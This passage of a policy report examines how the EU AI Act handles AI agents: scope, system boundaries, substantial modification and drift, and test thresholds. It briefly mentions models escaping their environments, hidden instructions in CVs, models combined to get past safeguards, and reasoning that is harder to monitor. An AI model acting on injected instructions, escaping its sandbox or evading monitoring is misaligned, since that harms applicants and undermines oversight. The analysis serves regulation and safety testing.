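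Even after a ruling for the Commission, withdrawing or recalling an unreleased model would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the measures they could require, such as restricting internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Such a restriction would address the cause of all the incidents in the table at the start of this section, and it would also apply to the next model.

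Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office had used its first requests for information to ask whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their incidents, so no decision has yet tested either reading of the Act.

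## Where the requirements are vague for systems that act

The argument over unreleased models concerns a few companies, but anyone who sells an agent has to work out whether the rules cover it, how much of its surroundings to test, which later changes require a new test, and how good the result has to be. European law answers each of these questions only in part.

### Whether the rules cover agents

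Nannini and colleagues say legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined in the AI Act so that they wouldn't have to update the wording with every new design. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient, but in April 2026 it still described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" on its website.

The Commission has since dealt with agents in two sets of guidelines, neither of which is about security testing. Its May draft on high-risk systems treats agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, but the draft covers only classification, and the Commission promises separate guidelines on meeting the requirements. The other set explains when companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that the draft applied this duty to agents. If a provider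 can't tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must identify itself wherever that is likely. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the final version came out on 20 July.

The AI Act is unclear about agents that take on new purposes while working. Suppose a personnel manager asks a general office agent to "get the vacancy filled by Friday". The agent collects the CVs, ranks them and drafts the rejections, although nobody sold it or set it up for recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses such cases and concludes that the Act's rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't suit a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

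On the best reading now available, from the May draft, the provider is responsible for recruitment uses unless it has consistently excluded them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, so the provider can't put off the question until it sees what managers ask for. A careful provider would exclude recruitment in its sales materials and block the agent's access to recruitment software.

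The Act's testing duties depend on what a system is for, so defining "agent" would not by itself help the retailer. Some researchers therefore want any highly autonomous system to count as high-risk, whatever its field, which would include the refund agent. Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI, thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would also consider whether an agent can start work unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. The change would probably need new legislation, because the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already lists.

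### Where the system under test ends

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test "the system" but doesn't define where the system ends when an agent relies on other companies' tools and agents. Two provisions help a little. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems after release.

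CERRE gives the example of a hospital that links four AI systems from different suppliers. One gives each patient a risk score for surgery, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as planned in its original assessment. The scores improve, but a given score now means something different, so the ward system may miss a patient who is getting worse. The ward system itself hasn't changed, and its supplier's old test results still look good.

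Testing the parts of a system separately can miss a great deal, because good test results for each of two models don't establish that they are safe together. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The researchers were studying people who deliberately combine models to get around safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often models fail when combined for legitimate purposes.

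It is also hard to work out afterwards which part failed. In another experiment that Nugteren cites, leading AI models identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and remained unsure about 15% to 30% of them. A real investigation would be harder, because each company usually has only its own logs. Reports may also go to different authorities, since the model's provider reports to the AI Office and the provider of a high-risk system reports to a national authority.

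Nugteren suggests dividing the testing according to what each company can see. The model's provider would document how the model behaves with other agents and which of these interactions it hasn't tested. The companies that build and use the agent would test it in its real surroundings. They can't test it with every agent it might encounter, but they can check how it responds to conflicting instructions or to an agent with opposing goals.

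For the CV agent, a sensible reading is that the system includes everything the provider chose or configured: the model, scaffolding, tools, memory and standing instructions. The provider can't test every outside agent, but it can simulate a hostile one. The employer should then test the connections it adds. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible to the authority for the whole product, including a model rented from a supplier. If the supplier is at fault, the provider has to rely on their contract.

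According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority took the position in February 2026 that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for how the agent handles personal data, even when the agent acts autonomously.

The companies may not know about one another's changes. Suppose the retailer connects the refund agent to another supplier's loyalty-points agent in July. CERRE finds that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, even when the change creates a high-risk system. The software firm's contract should therefore require the retailer to notify it of such changes.

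CERRE also points out a possible conflict between two parts of Article 25. A firm that forbids high-risk uses of its product doesn't have to help a customer who ignores the ban, but component suppliers have no such exception. So the firm might still have to help if someone builds its product into a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### When a change makes a new product

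Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. CERRE calls the breadth of the original assessment a strategic choice, because a provider that assesses more possibilities at the start will have fewer changes to reassess.

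Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Anticipated adaptation:** the agent picks a different tool from its documented list, or uses something it read earlier in the same session. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it isn't a substantial modification.
- **Continuous learning:** the agent's model is itself updated with data from live use. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it.
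- **Emergent drift:** the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or its stored memories gradually change how it works, although nobody has changed the software.

CERRE works through several changes to a recruitment system much like the CV agent and leaves some of them open. The most likely answers are these:

| Change | Substantial modification? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regular retraining on new applications of the same kind | Probably not, if planned | The results must stay within the limits the provider assessed |
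| The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Depends | The provider may or may not have tested that setting |
| The provider switches to a newer model | Probably, unless planned | Accuracy and resistance to attack can both change |
| The provider adds analysis of applicants' videos | Yes, unless planned | New data and a new function bring new risks |
| The employer also uses the system for promotions | Probably | The provider assessed it only for recruitment |

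Drift is harder to classify. Suppose the CV agent keeps notes on which applicants the manager invites, and after six months it ranks graduates of one university higher, although its code, model and tools have not changed. This is anticipated adaptation if the provider assessed how such notes could affect rankings and the effect stays within the limits it set. If the provider never considered the notes, nobody has assessed the agent's new behaviour.

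The question remains open under the older product rules. The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding guide to product law, treats a software change as substantial if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's function, type or performance in an unanticipated way; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and the modified product is then supplied or put into service. The CV agent has been running at the same employer throughout, so it is unclear whether anyone has supplied it again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch between rules for one-off updates and systems that change gradually the deepest tension in the current framework.

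They also make the bold claim that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They reason that a provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves within the limits it assessed. A provider that can't detect drift can't show this, so it fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

The word "currently" is wrong because the high-risk duties hadn't started to apply when the paper appeared in April 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. From then on, the argument is convincing for an agent that keeps no usable record of its memory and tools, because Article 12 requires logs that help people spot substantial modifications, and such an agent wouldn't have them.

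The claim is weaker for a provider that keeps good records but can't interpret them. Nannini and colleagues concede in a footnote that there are no published tools yet for demonstrating conformity for drift in groups of agents. Taken strictly, their argument would imply a ban on every high-risk group of agents that can drift, however careful its provider. Article 8 supports a milder reading, because it requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. But a provider can choose a simpler design, such as one that clears the agent's memory after each vacancy, so the lack of better methods would be a poor excuse for choosing permanent memory without any way to check its effects.

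Even where the claim holds, such agents could still be sold in practice. The CV agent's provider certifies its own product, so a drifting agent could stay on sale until an authority or a rejected applicant noticed the drift.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and deciding in advance how much difference triggers a review. The CV agent's provider could have it rank the same 200 invented CVs every Monday, several times with its current memory and several times with none. If the two sets of rankings start to differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the memory is the likely cause.

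The Cyber Resilience Act is a useful comparison for new tools because it defines substantial modification in much the same way. According to CERRE, under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, the question is whether an update introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Letting the refund agent change delivery addresses would make a new attack possible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final version on 27 July 2026. The final guidance covers substantial modification, among other subjects, and includes 67 practical examples, but it isn't binding.

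When a changed system needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide doesn't require the company to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. If the CV agent gets a new model, its provider has to repeat the attacks with doctored CVs, but not the test showing that the email tool can write only to applicants, provided the tool's code hasn't changed.

CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes adds up to a substantial modification. Such checks would suit agents well, since a provider could otherwise add one seemingly harmless tool each month and have a very different product by the end of the year.

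### What counts as passing

The AI Act calls for "appropriate" thresholds and the European code for state-of-the-art evaluations, but neither specifies a maximum attack success rate or when to stop testing. Without a stopping rule, a threshold can be almost meaningless.

Suppose the CV agent's provider sets a threshold of 1% for the attack success rate and passes the agent if a batch of 300 doctored CVs produces no successes. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each batch has about a 5% chance of producing none. A provider that keeps running new batches without improving the agent has about an even chance of passing within 14 batches. It could then truthfully report 300 failed attacks against a threshold it had fixed in advance.

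The Act's requirement for "prior defined" metrics and thresholds makes most sense if the provider must also set the number of attempts and the stopping condition in advance. The provider should also decide beforehand how skilled the attackers will be and how long they will have, because a team that stops after two days may miss what it would have found in the third week. Annex IV requires all test reports, so the file should include the 13 failed batches too.

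The provider can derive its own threshold from the harm that successful attacks would cause. An employer might receive 10,000 applications a year, of which 200 contain hidden instructions. If 1% of those attacks succeeded, about two applicants a year would reach the shortlist by cheating, and at 10% about 20 would. The provider could argue that two is tolerable if a person interviews everyone on the shortlist. An authority might disagree, but it could examine the provider's reasoning as well as the percentage.

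### Whether the vagueness is a fault

Supporters of open wording argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. CERRE warns that rigid criteria "may quickly fall out of step" with technology and market practice, and that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their products. Such a definition could harm security if a firm delayed a fix because it feared having to repeat its conformity assessment.

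Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Nannini and colleagues note that critics find this rule both too broad and too narrow. Removing a model's refusals can take very little computing power, so a company could make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the threshold.

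A legal limit on attack success rates would have a similar problem. In Anthropic's coding tests, the same model would have passed or failed a 10% limit depending on how strong the attacker was. Nannini and colleagues describe problems in the research too: benchmarks that don't match real needs, heavy reliance on biased AI judges, and hard-to-reproduce results for groups of agents.

Critics reply that flexible wording lets developers judge their own compliance. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies' good faith and commercial incentives end up substituting for work that regulators should do. Regulators also have limited means to check, because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and judging whether a threshold is appropriate takes much longer than comparing a result with a number.

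The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A firm that attacks its own agent for three months will probably find more weaknesses than a competitor that stops after three days, and the more careful firm's file will look worse as a result. Its managers may reasonably ask why they should pay for the extra weeks.

Official clarification can take a long time. The European Commission's report on how to interpret the code's rules on responsibility for risk, for example, appeared 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began.

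The argument for flexibility is convincing for the pass mark but much less so for the test procedure. Regulators don't need to know what agents will look like in 2030 to require companies to fix a stopping rule in advance, report every batch and retest after a change of model. DORA already works this way for banks. It prescribes how often to test and who may run the tests but sets no pass mark. Companies could follow such rules and still test badly, but outsiders could spot this more easily.

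Examples can also make rules clearer without adding numbers. European guidance on medical devices lists software changes that do and don't count as significant, and includes a flowchart for deciding. CERRE recommends similar lists for the AI Act. Such guidance would resolve most of the questions in the table above, and the Commission could update it without new legislation.

### A public list of testing choices

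Martino Lena agrees that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target and proposes making developers' choices visible instead. The AI Office would publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a judgment that science can't settle. It could follow the stages of the existing code, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would remain free to decide as they liked, but they would record each decision and the principle behind it.

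Martino Lena takes three examples from public documents:

- When OpenAI tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes. This avoids underestimating a model that is able to do something but declines, at the risk of overestimating one that can't.
- OpenAI released the same model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard.
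- Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

Each decision may be defensible, but Martino Lena objects that developers don't have to present them as decisions. With a common list, the AI Office could see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest and ask them why.

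The list would probably help most with the decision to stop testing. If every developer had to state how many attacks it ran, why it stopped and whether it had planned to stop there, a company that kept testing until it got a clean batch would have to admit it or lie. A small regulator could also compare these entries much faster than it could read each company's full justification.

The proposal has weaknesses. Companies could fill the list with standard phrases, and their lawyers would encourage this, since a frank explanation could later appear in a lawsuit. People could also disagree about which choices science can't settle. For example, counting refusals as successes is a common-sense way to get an upper estimate of a model's abilities, and many engineers would call that a technical decision. Disclosure alone also wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model after a poor choice.

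Martino Lena would introduce the list through the next revision of the code, so it would apply only to companies that sign the code. The CV agent's provider wouldn't have to fill it in. A national authority could still ask the same questions when it requests that provider's file, starting with why the testing stopped when it did.
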